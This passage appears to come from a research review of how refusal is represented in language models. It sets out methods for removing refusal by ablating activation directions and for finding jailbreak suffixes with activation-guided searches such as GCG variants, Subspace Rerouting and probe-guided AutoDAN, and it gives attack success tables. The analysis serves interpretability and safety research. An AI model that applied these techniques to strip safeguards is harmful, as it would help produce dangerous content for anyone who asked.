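A value of zero means an even chance of a refusal. They chose the candidate whose ablation gave the lowest average on 32 further harmful requests. To qualify, a candidate had to push the average above zero on harmless requests when added, and leave the model's output on those requests almost unchanged when ablated.

They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because an ablation close to the output could stop the model from producing the word "I" without affecting whatever made it refuse. The directions they chose came from between about a quarter and three-quarters of the way through each model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the final layer, which the argument from the DPO loss describes.

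Arditi and colleagues removed the chosen direction by ablating it at every layer and token position. They added it only at the layer it came from, using the full difference of means, which moves a harmless request's activation by the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. After ablation, they refused far fewer and gave many answers that Llama Guard 2 labelled unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

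Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, but only in a sense limited to the conditions they tested. Necessary means that the model stopped refusing these harmful requests when the direction was missing, and sufficient means that adding the direction made the model refuse these harmless ones. The results don't rule out other directions that would pass the same tests, or other kinds of request that the model refuses in a different way. Arditi and colleagues describe the work as an existence proof, not a careful study of how best to find the direction, and they acknowledge that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

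An edit that damaged the whole model would also reduce refusals, so they compared benchmark scores before and after. For the largest model in each family, scores for general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC) and school mathematics (GSM8K) changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics chat models refuse to discuss. All these benchmarks ran without a chat template, so they test the model's knowledge better than how well it converses.

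Some of the edited models' answers were harmless even though they weren't refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the edited Gemma 7B gave something close to a bath bomb recipe. The phrase-based score counted this as a non-refusal, but Llama Guard 2 labelled it safe.

### Differences between models

Arditi and colleagues also tested the permanent weight edit, which is equivalent to ablation, on 159 HarmBench requests and used the benchmark's classifier to judge the responses. They ran the edited models with and without the default system prompt, which is a set of developer instructions placed before the conversation.

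| Model | Attack success, unedited | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt made little difference for Qwen but a large difference for Llama 2. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further analysis suggested that its wording doesn't fully explain the gap. With this prompt in place, the classifier rejected more than 95% of the edited Llama 2 70B's answers, even though the edited weights could no longer write along the direction. If most of those answers were refusals, the direction was not necessary for refusal under that prompt.

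The effect of adding the direction also varied between models. On the harmless requests used to select the direction, adding it raised the average log-odds of refusal to 7.7 in Llama 3 8B, which overwhelmingly favors refusal, but only to 0.13 in Llama 3 70B, which is close to even odds.

A small replication, published as a forum post, used a language model as the judge and found a similarly wide spread. Removing one direction gave about 91% compliance in Qwen-1.8B-Chat but only 21% in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Model family doesn't explain this difference, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached about 80% in the same replication.

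### Better directions and more directions

Editing one direction could work poorly because refusal involves several directions, or because the difference of means is a poor estimate of the one that matters. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for better estimates. They kept the model's weights fixed and used gradients to find a direction whose removal would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and whose addition would make it refuse harmless requests.

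Ablating the optimised directions was about as effective as ablating differences of means, and it did less damage. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA unedited, 52.8 with the difference of means ablated and 56.7 with the optimised direction ablated. Averaged over seven models, using the optimised directions avoided 40% of the loss caused by ablating the difference of means. Some of the side effects therefore come from other content that the difference of means captures. The search for optimised directions still depended partly on the earlier method, because Wollschläger and colleagues used the difference of means to generate the target refusals and harmful answers.

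They then searched for whole regions of directions. A refusal cone is the set of all combinations of some perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ with weights that are not negative:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

In two dimensions, with $b_1$ and $b_2$ as the coordinate axes, the cone is the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are zero or positive, excluding the origin. The weights can't be negative because adding the reverse of a refusal direction would make refusal less likely. Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of several dimensions in which every direction mediates refusal, and take this as evidence against a single refusal direction.

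A cone shows that many different edits work, but it doesn't show how many mechanisms are behind them. Even a very simple mechanism can produce a cone. Suppose that a model refuses whenever the two coordinates of an activation add up to more than 4, and that a harmful request produces $(3, 3)$. Removing either coordinate leaves a total of 3, so the model no longer refuses. If a harmless request produces $(0, 0)$, adding 5 to either coordinate causes a refusal. Every direction between the two axes also passes both tests, even though the decision depends only on the total.

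Wollschläger and colleagues address part of this problem with a stricter criterion. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers may turn a change along one into a change along the other. The researchers call directions representationally independent if intervening on one leaves the others unaffected across the layers, including through nonlinear effects. They found several refusal directions that meet this criterion, and infer that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. But the coordinates in the example above are also independent where the edit takes place, since removing one leaves the other at 3. Independence is good evidence of separate signals, but those signals may still feed a single decision.

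Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) argue in *SOM Directions Are Better than One* that refusal directions need not be perpendicular. They used a self-organising map, a method that spreads a grid of points over a cloud of data so that neighbouring points cover neighbouring regions. They fitted the map to activations from harmful requests, then subtracted the average harmless activation from each point to get a direction. With only one point, this gives the difference of means. Many of the directions were moderately or strongly aligned with each other.

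Removing several of these directions together gave a higher attack success rate than removing the difference-of-means direction alone in all eight models tested. The gain was small where one direction already worked well, as in Qwen2.5-3B (from 88.1% to 93.7%), and large in Llama 3 8B (from 15.1% to 88.1%).

Their results also help to distinguish a poor estimate of one direction from a real need for several, because they tested the optimised directions of Wollschläger and colleagues one at a time. In Gemma 2 9B, the difference of means reached 38.9%, the best optimised direction 91.8%, and several directions together 96.3%, so the main problem in that model was apparently the estimate. In Llama 3 8B, the best optimised direction reached only 32.1%, so more than one direction does seem to matter. The same applies to Llama 2 7B with its default system prompt, where no single direction exceeded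 1.3% and several together reached 59.1%.

Ablating one of several closely aligned directions can leave part of the others in place, even when the group is almost one-dimensional. Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have a stable rank of $2/1.9$, or about 1.05, but ablating the first leaves the second with $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2}$, or about 44%, of its length. If that remainder is enough to trigger a refusal, ablating one direction will not prevent it.

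The size of the advantage is less certain than its existence. Piras and colleagues searched for combinations of directions that a judge scored highly on separate validation requests, so some of the gain may come from the search. Their figures also differ from earlier ones on the same benchmark. When they tried to reproduce the 22.6% success rate that Arditi and colleagues reported for Llama 2 7B, they got 0%. Their unedited Qwen 7B had a success rate of 43.4%, compared with 7.0% in Arditi and colleagues' table.

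### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Some of the directions may represent different steps in producing a refusal. A model could first detect that a request is harmful and then trigger a refusal, in which case editing either step might change the answer. The difference of means alone can't distinguish these steps, because the model refuses most of the harmful requests and almost none of the harmless ones.

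In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activations in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template that follows it. For each of these requests, they checked whether its activation was more similar to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for accepted harmless ones.

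At the end of the request, the exceptions mostly grouped by whether they were harmful. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused them, although in Llama 2 this pattern appeared only in later layers. The template tokens also contribute to refusal. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. Arditi and colleagues took all their candidate directions from template tokens, so their directions probably reflect the decision to refuse more than the recognition of harm.

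Grouping is only a correlation, and adding a direction from either position makes a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. They appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. An unedited model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction, estimated at the end of the request, tended to change the reply to one such as "Certainly", as if the model now took the request to be harmful. Adding the refusal direction left the reply at "No". The two edits had different effects on the same question, which is stronger evidence for two representations than a low cosine similarity would be.

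Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a similar conclusion by breaking activations into smaller parts. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i\, d_i$$

Each dictionary entry $d_i$ is a feature, $a_i$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant vector. Most strengths are zero for any given activation, so researchers can often link a feature to a recognisable topic or kind of word.

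Yeo and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they started from the features best aligned with the refusal direction and kept those with the largest estimated effect on the first word of the answer. They treated the features that appeared in every category, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, as refusal features, and those that appeared in only some categories as harm features.

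Intervening on the shared features defeated refusal more often than intervening on the category-specific ones, even within the category a feature was specific to. Suppressing the harm features, to test whether they drive the refusal features, weakened the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets of features a hundred times larger weakened them by 5% and 19%. Suppressing the harm features also lowered the probability that the answer would begin with "I", by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. These results support a causal chain from recognising particular harms to refusing, although about half of the refusal features' strength remained when the harm features were suppressed.

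Yeo and colleagues considered only features aligned with the known refusal direction, so they could have missed a refusal mechanism unrelated to it. The labels "harm" and "refusal" depend on how many categories share a feature, which is an indirect guide to what the feature represents. They also used autoencoders trained on the base models rather than the chat models, although earlier work found that such autoencoders usually transfer well.

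Zhao and colleagues provide some independent support. They found that harmfulness directions differ more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. Together, the two studies suggest that a model detects harm in many ways and that these signals feed into a smaller set of refusal directions. If so, the number of directions researchers find would depend on which stage they examine.

### Refusal in models without attention

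All of these experiments used transformers. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that has no attention and instead carries a running summary of the text, which it updates at each token. Removing the model's own refusal direction, computed as a difference of means, raised the attack success rate from 10.5% to 41.5%, as judged by Llama Guard 3. Such a direction therefore affects refusal in this architecture too, although most attacks still failed.

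They also tested whether different architectures share the same refusal direction. They ran the same harmful and harmless requests through Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon-Mamba and found the rotation that best lined up the two sets of activations. A rotation can't stretch or reshape a set of points, so it is less able than a general linear map to force a match. Removing a direction carried over from Llama by this rotation raised the attack success rate on Falcon-Mamba to 44.0%, about as much as removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction. Removing a random direction carried over the same way left the rate at 9.0%.

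This is weaker evidence of a shared representation than it may appear, because the rotation was fitted to a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. Such a fit would tend to line up the main difference between those groups in any two models that distinguish them. A better test is whether the match extends to categories of harm left out of the fitting. Bosco and Srinivasan trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests and held out one category at a time. In the hardest category, Falcon-Mamba's own classifier scored 0.78 and the one carried over from a transformer scored 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

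Results for other architectures were mixed. In RWKV-6, a recurrent model, removing the transferred direction raised attack success from 3.0% to 54.7%, but removing a random one raised it to 32.3%, so more than half of the increase could come from disturbing the model, whichever direction is removed. In Zamba2-7B, which combines attention with state-space layers, removing the transferred direction from the outputs of the state-space layers raised attack success from 8.9% to 93.3%, compared with 22.8% for a random direction. Removing the transferred direction from the attention outputs gave an attack success of only 16.7%, which was too small an effect to be conclusive.

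Falcon-Mamba also shows why an experiment has to intervene. A classifier could identify harmful requests almost perfectly from the model's step size, an internal quantity that controls how strongly each token changes the running summary. But holding the step size constant had no effect on refusal, so refusal did not depend on the information about harm found there.

### Whether ordinary text can have the same effect

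Ablation can put a model into states that no request would produce, so it doesn't show whether a request could have the same effect. Suppose harmful requests average a projection of 6 on the refusal direction and harmless requests average 2. Ablation sets the projection to 0 for both, at every layer and token.

Text can at least move activations a long way along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues saw this with an optimised suffix in one small model, and Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, saw it with an ordinary change of format. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, both in open form and as multiple-choice questions that required a one-letter answer. The model almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions it usually refused in open form.

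The cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 when those usually refused questions were open-ended and 0.035 to 0.038 when they were multiple-choice. Harmless questions scored about 0.03, so changing the format lowered the similarity almost to that level. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3-8B, where the similarities were close to zero in both formats, and Epifantsev and colleagues treat that result as only suggestive. Choosing a letter also reveals much less information than a written explanation.

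The lower projection may not be the main reason that the model stopped refusing. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the attention components that contributed most to the choice of letter, the probability that the response would open with a refusal rose from below 1% to about 5%. Disabling random components in the same layers had little effect. So competition from the letter answer explains some of the missing refusals, but the probability remained far below its level for open questions.

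Yeo and colleagues found a similar pattern in harmful requests disguised as innocent ones. They had a language model rewrite the disguised requests plainly, then compared the activations for the two versions. When the model being tested answered the disguised version but refused the plain one, its refusal features were weaker on the disguised version, by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama. When the disguise failed, the reductions were 18% and 10%. Wording can therefore weaken, though not eliminate, the same features that an activation edit targets. But rewording also changes much else in the activations, so the comparison doesn't establish that the weaker features caused the harmful answers.

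## Experiments that use activations to search for prompts

Wording alone can weaken the internal signals that lead to a refusal, as the multiple-choice questions and disguised requests showed. An attacker with white-box access can search for such wording automatically by scoring each candidate prompt on the activations it produces. Prompts found this way move activations away from refusal, but how often the model then gives harmful help varies a great deal between models, and even more between judges.

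### One suffix in one small model

The idea goes back to an experiment in which Arditi and colleagues studied a single adversarial suffix that defeats refusal in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They collected 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses and ran each one unaltered, with the adversarial suffix, and with a freshly sampled random suffix of the same length. The random suffix controlled for the effect of appending any text. In each run, they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer.

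The similarity was high for the unaltered requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix it dropped to about the level of harmless requests.

To find out why, they examined the eight attention heads whose outputs contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. Attention heads are the separate units of a layer's attention, and each draws on earlier tokens in its own way. These eight normally drew mainly on the request. With the adversarial suffix in place, they drew on the suffix instead and contributed much less to the refusal direction.

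Even when a suffix lowers the projection onto the refusal direction and the model complies, the drop may not have caused the compliance. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that GCG suffixes divert attention, which suppresses the model's representation of the instruction. The drop could then be a side effect, because later computation receives less information about the harmful request. One could test this by adding the refusal direction back while the suffix is present and checking whether refusals return.

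Arditi and colleagues also note that an earlier study found that adversarial suffixes left the representation of harmfulness largely unchanged. That finding is compatible with their own result if harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, as Zhao and colleagues later argued. Arditi and colleagues' observation covers one suffix in one model, and they don't present it as a full account of how suffixes work.

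### From an observation to a search target

Directional ablation makes a model refuse less by removing a component of its activations, and the suffix experiment shows that text can shrink the same component. These results suggest searching for prompts with that reduction as the objective. GCG scores a suffix by how likely it makes the model to open its response agreeably. An activation-based search instead scores a suffix by the projection of the activations on the refusal direction, and selects suffixes that bring this projection close to zero or make it negative.

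With this change, the attacker doesn't have to guess how a compliant answer would begin. Scoring a candidate also takes less compute, because the model only has to run up to the layer where the attacker reads the activation.

Editing a prompt changes activations much less selectively than ablation, which changes one component of an activation and leaves the rest alone. Suppose that one coordinate of an activation measures refusal and another measures how clearly the model represents the user's request, and that a harmful request gives $(6, 5)$. Ablating the first coordinate gives $(0, 5)$, and the model answers the request. Adding one suffix to the prompt might also give $(0, 5)$, while another gives $(0, 0)$ because it changes the request to a question about something else. An objective that depends only on the first coordinate gives both suffixes the same score.

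Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, give a theoretical reason to expect that suffixes of the useful kind exist. They treat the prompt as a matrix of numbers, its token embeddings, that an attacker could change continuously. Let $Y$ be a direction in activation space that separates answering from refusing, and let $J$ now be the Jacobian of the activation with respect to the prompt. Then $J^\top Y$ is the gradient of the refusal signal with respect to the prompt. Chen and colleagues remove from it everything that would alter the model's reading of the harmful meaning:

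$$R_Y = P_{\mathcal{U}^\perp}\big(J^\top Y\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ contains the changes to the prompt that affect the harmful meaning, and $P_{\mathcal{U}^\perp}$ is the projection onto the directions perpendicular to $\mathcal{U}$. The projected gradient, $R_Y$, is called a refusal-escape direction. For example, if the prompt has only two coordinates and the refusal signal rises by 2 per unit of the first and by 1 per unit of the second, the gradient is $(2, 1)$. If the harmful meaning depends only on the first coordinate, $R_Y = (0, 1)$. Lowering the second coordinate then weakens refusal without changing the meaning.

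If refusal depended only on the harmful meaning, $R_Y$ would be zero. Chen and colleagues prove that several standard parts of a transformer, including normalisation and the connections that carry activations from layer to layer, contribute to $R_Y$ unless exact conditions hold. The attention and feed-forward parts would have to cancel these contributions while still serving harmless requests, which creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness. This argument does not depend on DPO or stock refusals, so if it holds, varied refusal data would not remove the weakness.

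The theory depends on strong assumptions, mainly that the changes affecting harmful meaning form a well-defined subspace around each prompt. It also deals with small continuous changes, but an attacker has to choose whole tokens, and there may be no token that moves the prompt in the right direction.

### Rerouting activations in small models

*Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) tested the idea on four models with between one and three billion parameters. Its method, Subspace Rerouting, uses gradients to choose token replacements, as GCG does, but targets a region of activation space instead of an opening phrase.

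They defined that region in several ways. In one version, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their activations, then searched for a suffix that makes the probe classify a harmful request as harmless. In another, they searched for a suffix that moves the activations' projection on the refusal direction to a chosen value on the harmless side. To train the probes and compute the directions, they used 60 harmful requests and rewrote each one into a harmless request by changing a few words. This should reduce the differences in topic and style that distort a difference of means.

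To judge the answers, Winninger and colleagues used a list of phrases to filter out explicit refusals, scored the rest with a language model, and checked ambiguous cases by hand. Their attack success rates were as follows.

| Model | No attack | GCG | Probe version | Refusal-direction version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 6% | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 80% | 40% |
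| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 53% | 84% | 54% |

The paper's headline range of 80% to 95% uses the better version for each model. The gain over GCG is large for the two Llama models and small for Qwen, which was already easy to attack. The GCG figure for Gemma matches a figure in the appendix for success within ten attempts, and single attempts succeeded only 20% of the time. A third version, which weakens the attention heads that contribute most to refusal, did worse. Its success rate was 14% to 34% on the Llama and Gemma models, even with several attempts. On Qwen, targeting randomly chosen heads in the last layers worked about as well as targeting the heads that contribute most to refusal.

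Outside Qwen, the version aimed at the refusal direction did much worse than the probe version. This is odd because a linear probe also measures an activation along a single direction, which Winninger and colleagues found was close to the refusal direction. They suspect that they chose a poor formula for the objective. The figures of 40% to 54% are therefore not a reliable measure of how useful the refusal direction is as a target, and the probe version's advantage is not evidence that refusal needs more than one direction.

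The experiments also help show whether text can produce the same activations as an edit, a question that ablation leaves open. Using 60 harmful requests to Llama 3.2 1B, Winninger and colleagues compared successful suffixes with direct edits at the same layers. Both made the projection on the refusal direction negative, but after each edit the activations drifted back towards refusal until the next edited layer. With the suffixes, they stayed on the harmless side even at layers the search had not targeted. The edited activations also differed more from those of ordinary prompts, while the suffixes changed the overall distribution of activations about as much as random text did.

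Ordinary inputs can therefore put this model into states where its refusal signal is reversed, and these states are more stable than the edited ones. The comparison somewhat favours the suffixes because it includes only those that worked. In a related test on the same model, changing the classification at one middle layer never prevented a refusal, because later layers changed it back.

A low projection often did not come with harmful help. One run produced 160 candidate suffixes for a single request, and 92 succeeded, but the suffix with the best objective value was not one of the 92. Longer suffixes often led the model to answer a different question. Llama answered nearly all of the requests about bombs with cake recipes that promised an "explosion" of flavours, which is the $(0, 0)$ case from the example above. Other answers offered harmless computer code that used the word "bomb". Winninger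 and colleagues attribute this to their source of harmful requests, AdvBench. They argue that the probes and directions partly encode programming because 46% of AdvBench's requests concern cybersecurity.

They also ran the search in reverse, looking for words that increase the projection on the refusal direction. In Llama 3.2 1B, this returned insults and words associated with crime. The direction therefore probably carries information about harmful or offensive content as well as the decision to refuse, because a direction that encoded only that decision would not obviously respond to insults.

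The four models had different alignment training. Winninger and colleagues list DPO only for the Llama models, but the probe version worked about as well on the others. These results don't suggest that preference optimisation creates the weakness, though evidence from four small models isn't conclusive.

Suffixes found on one model rarely worked on another. Transfer rates ranged from 0% to 33%, and half of the twelve pairings gave 0%. Winninger and colleagues attribute this to the precision of the attack, which fits a suffix to one model's activations.

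### Whether separate attacks converge

A known way to search for a jailbreak on a new request is to start from a suffix that worked on an earlier one. *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions* (LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues, 2025) builds on this method and reports that gradient-based attacks, and the starting points derived from them, gradually converge on a single compliance direction that suppresses refusal. This convergence is expected if refusal has one main weak point. Choosing starting points further along this direction raised success rates and reduced the computation needed.

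The result is good evidence of a shared route, but the attacks tested are similar. Gradient attacks usually optimise for a similar target, an agreeable opening of the model's reply, and they might converge because of that target even if the model had other weak points. A fairer test would include attacks that don't use gradients.

*HARC* (2026), a study of a proposed defence, compared how three jailbreaks move activations along separate directions for harmfulness and refusal while the model reads the prompt. DAN, a role-play prompt, suppressed refusal but not harmfulness. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request, suppressed harmfulness while the refusal signal stayed active. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppressed both. The harmfulness signal returned while the model was writing its answer, but the refusal signal came too late to change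 the answer.

These findings don't contradict LeVi and colleagues. A model could have one route that gradients find easily and several others that people and language models find by rewording. Some evidence also suggests that refused and successful prompts differ in a consistent way across datasets. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports an experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text. Moving the model's activations along a "jailbreak direction" led to harmful answers on up to 80.1% of requests it had refused, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction. Directions estimated from one set of attacks were also useful against others. Because the experiment edited the activations directly, it shows that the direction matters, but not that every successful prompt moves activations along it.

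### Activation-Guided GCG and its judges

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (*Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, 2026) make the most direct comparison between a refusal-direction objective and the ordinary GCG objective. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had already computed for it. Their attack, Activation-Guided GCG, changes only GCG's objective, and they tried five versions. One pushes the activation's projection onto the refusal direction towards zero at a single layer and token position, and another pushes it below zero there. A third covers every position at one layer, a fourth covers one position at every layer, and the fifth covers every position at every layer.

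For each objective, they searched for one suffix meant to work on any request, then tested it on harmful requests that the search had not used. They judged the responses with a list of refusal phrases, Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier.

| Method | Refusal phrases | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| One position, all layers | 76% | 0% | 0% |
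| One layer, all positions | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| One layer and position, pushed below zero | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| One layer and position, pushed to zero | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| All layers and positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direct ablation | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Prompts found with the broadest objective nearly match direct ablation when scored by the list of refusal phrases, but they almost never succeed according to the HarmBench classifier. At least 90% of the model's answers to these prompts contained no listed refusal phrase but weren't classified as harmful.

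The top row shows that the phrase list is a poor measure of attack success here. With no attack, 39% of the answers passed the phrase-list check, although neither of the other judges found any of them harmful. Presumably the model refused in words that the list doesn't include. An attack could therefore raise this figure by changing how the model phrases its refusals, without getting the model to help.

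An answer without a refusal phrase may also address a different question, as Llama's cake recipes did, or make no sense. The scores alone don't show how often each happened with Llama 2.

The objective and the phrase list may also partly measure the same thing. Winninger and colleagues compared the refusal directions of Llama 3.2 1B with the model's output vocabulary and found that the closest words in the later layers included "cannot" and "I", the usual first word of a refusal. Reducing the projection in those layers would therefore tend to make such words less likely, whatever the model writes next. For a similar reason, Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers when choosing a direction. The objective that covers every layer includes these late layers, which could explain why it did best by the phrase list but not by HarmBench. This explanation is a conjecture, because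 the vocabulary test used a different model.

Ordinary errors by the HarmBench classifier are unlikely to explain a gap of 90 points, because Mu found it competitive with the other judges tested. It might do worse on the odd text that suffixes can provoke, which is why Mu recommends testing judges on more than one kind of attack. But it accepted 62% of the answers after ablation, and Llama Guard independently gave low scores to every suffix.

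The experiment's implications for refusal also depend on which judge is used. Cakar and colleagues conclude from the phrase scores that refusal is distributed across layers and positions, because the broadest objective did best, though they acknowledge that it may have done so only because it gave the search more informative gradients. On HarmBench, however, the narrowest objective scored 4% and the broadest 1%. With one suffix per objective, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance, so these results don't support a conclusion about where refusal is located.

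Standard GCG scored 0% on HarmBench in Cakar and colleagues' comparison, which gave every method the same short search because computing power was limited. For the same model, Llama 2 7B, Arditi and colleagues list HarmBench results of 34.5% when GCG searches separately for each request and 20.0% for a version that uses one suffix for many requests. The comparison therefore shows at most that activation objectives progress faster at the start, and can't establish which objective would do better with more time.

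*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate search for suffixes that imitate an internal edit that suppresses refusal. The experiment used 22 harmful requests on four models and scored the responses with the HarmBench classifier. Requests with the suffixes succeeded more often than the unaltered requests, which succeeded on one to three of the 22 (4.5% to 13.6%). But the effect was much weaker than when the same method imitated an edit that makes a model answer in German. Text can therefore imitate some internal edits better than others, and edits that suppress refusal seem to be among the harder ones.

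### Success rates by model size

Cakar and colleagues also report that success falls as models get larger, but these results come from Soft-GCG, an attack that doesn't use the refusal direction. Like GCG, it optimizes the prompt to make an agreeable opening more likely. GCG swaps whole tokens, while Soft-GCG keeps a weighted blend of tokens at each position, adjusts the weights using the gradient, and gradually sharpens each blend until one token dominates. On Llama 2, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG, and scored higher by the phrase list.

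As measured by the phrase list, the attack's success rates on Google's Gemma 3 family were 57.7% for the one-billion-parameter model, 33.6% for the four-billion model and 0% for the twelve-billion model. The rate was 100% for a model with 270 million parameters, but the attack had made that model incoherent, and the phrase list counted its incoherent responses as successes.

Cakar and colleagues suggest that larger models may encode refusal in more dimensions. Their experiment can't test this, because they measured neither the rank of refusal nor the effect of removing any direction. A simpler explanation is that the searches were short and larger models may need longer ones. Cakar and colleagues say they chose not to run longer searches, partly out of concern for safety. The models may also differ in how much safety training they had.

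Vocabulary size is another confound. Gemma 3 has about 262,000 possible tokens, roughly twice as many as Llama 3, and Soft-GCG has to learn a weight for each one at every position. This could make all the Gemma models harder to attack than models from other families, but it can't explain the decline from one Gemma model to the next, since they share a vocabulary.

The judge is a more serious problem. On Llama 2, 39% of answers passed the judge's phrase list without any attack. That test used different requests and a different model, so the figure doesn't carry over to Gemma, but it shows that a rate such as 33.6% could occur with few or no harmful answers. The Gemma results need an unattacked baseline and a judge that assesses the content before we can conclude much from them about model size.

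### Scoring prompts with a probe

An attacker can also use activations without computing gradients over tokens. Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, modified an earlier attack called AutoDAN. AutoDAN starts from a jailbreak prompt written by a person and produces many variants by swapping words for synonyms. It scores each variant by how likely the model is to begin its response with an agreeable phrase, keeps the best, and repeats. Collu and colleagues replaced this score with the output of a probe that reads the activation partway through the model and estimates the chance that the model will refuse.

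They trained the probes on about 10,000 prompts, roughly half of them harmful. To stop the probes from relying on style, they had a language model write additional harmful prompts in the style of harmless ones and vice versa. By the middle layers of each model, the best probes classified over 99% of new prompts correctly. The labels record whether a prompt belongs to a class that models should refuse, not whether the probed model refused it, so the probes may detect harmful content as much as refusal.

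The tests covered 100 harmful requests and three models. A language model judged the answers and counted those that gave some harmful information as successes. One person judged 100 answers without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with the model on 98. In the table, the ranges cover probes of different types at different layers, and the times are averages for producing and scoring one round of variants.

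| Model | Original prompt only | AutoDAN | With a probe | Time, AutoDAN | Time, with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 100% | 92–100% | 0.69 s | 0.32–0.58 s |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 4% | 87% | 82–96% | 0.80 s | 0.31–0.50 s |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0% | 89% | 28–82% | 17.44 s | 1.47–8.18 s |

The probe seems to contribute very little on the two smaller models. Collu and colleagues reversed the score so that the search kept the variants the probe rated most likely to be refused. The attack still succeeded on 90% to 99% of requests for Llama and 89% to 92% for Qwen3Guard, so swapping synonyms and trying many variants was apparently enough.

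The choice of probe mattered more on the 27-billion-parameter model. Probes at the first layer gave success rates of 28% and 32%, while probes at later layers gave 73% to 82%. Collu and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal guides the search on more robust models. However, they did not run the reversed score on this model. The first-layer probes might have steered the search towards bad variants, and the later probes could be no better than random selection. A search that picked variants at random would distinguish between these explanations.

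More accurate probes did not always lead to more successful attacks. Among the simplest probes on the large model, one with 96.7% accuracy gave a success rate of 82%, while a deeper one with 99.5% accuracy gave 73%. A probe can detect refusal accurately from an activation without showing which small change of wording will reduce it.

On the large model, the 82% probe cut the time for producing and scoring variants by 72%, but the average time for a whole attack fell only 13%, from 868 to 754 seconds. Attack times varied so much between requests that Collu and colleagues don't consider this difference statistically significant. The overall saving was smaller because each round also took an average of about 27 seconds for other work, such as generating full answers from the best variants and judging them, which the probe doesn't shorten. The probe-guided search also needed slightly more rounds.

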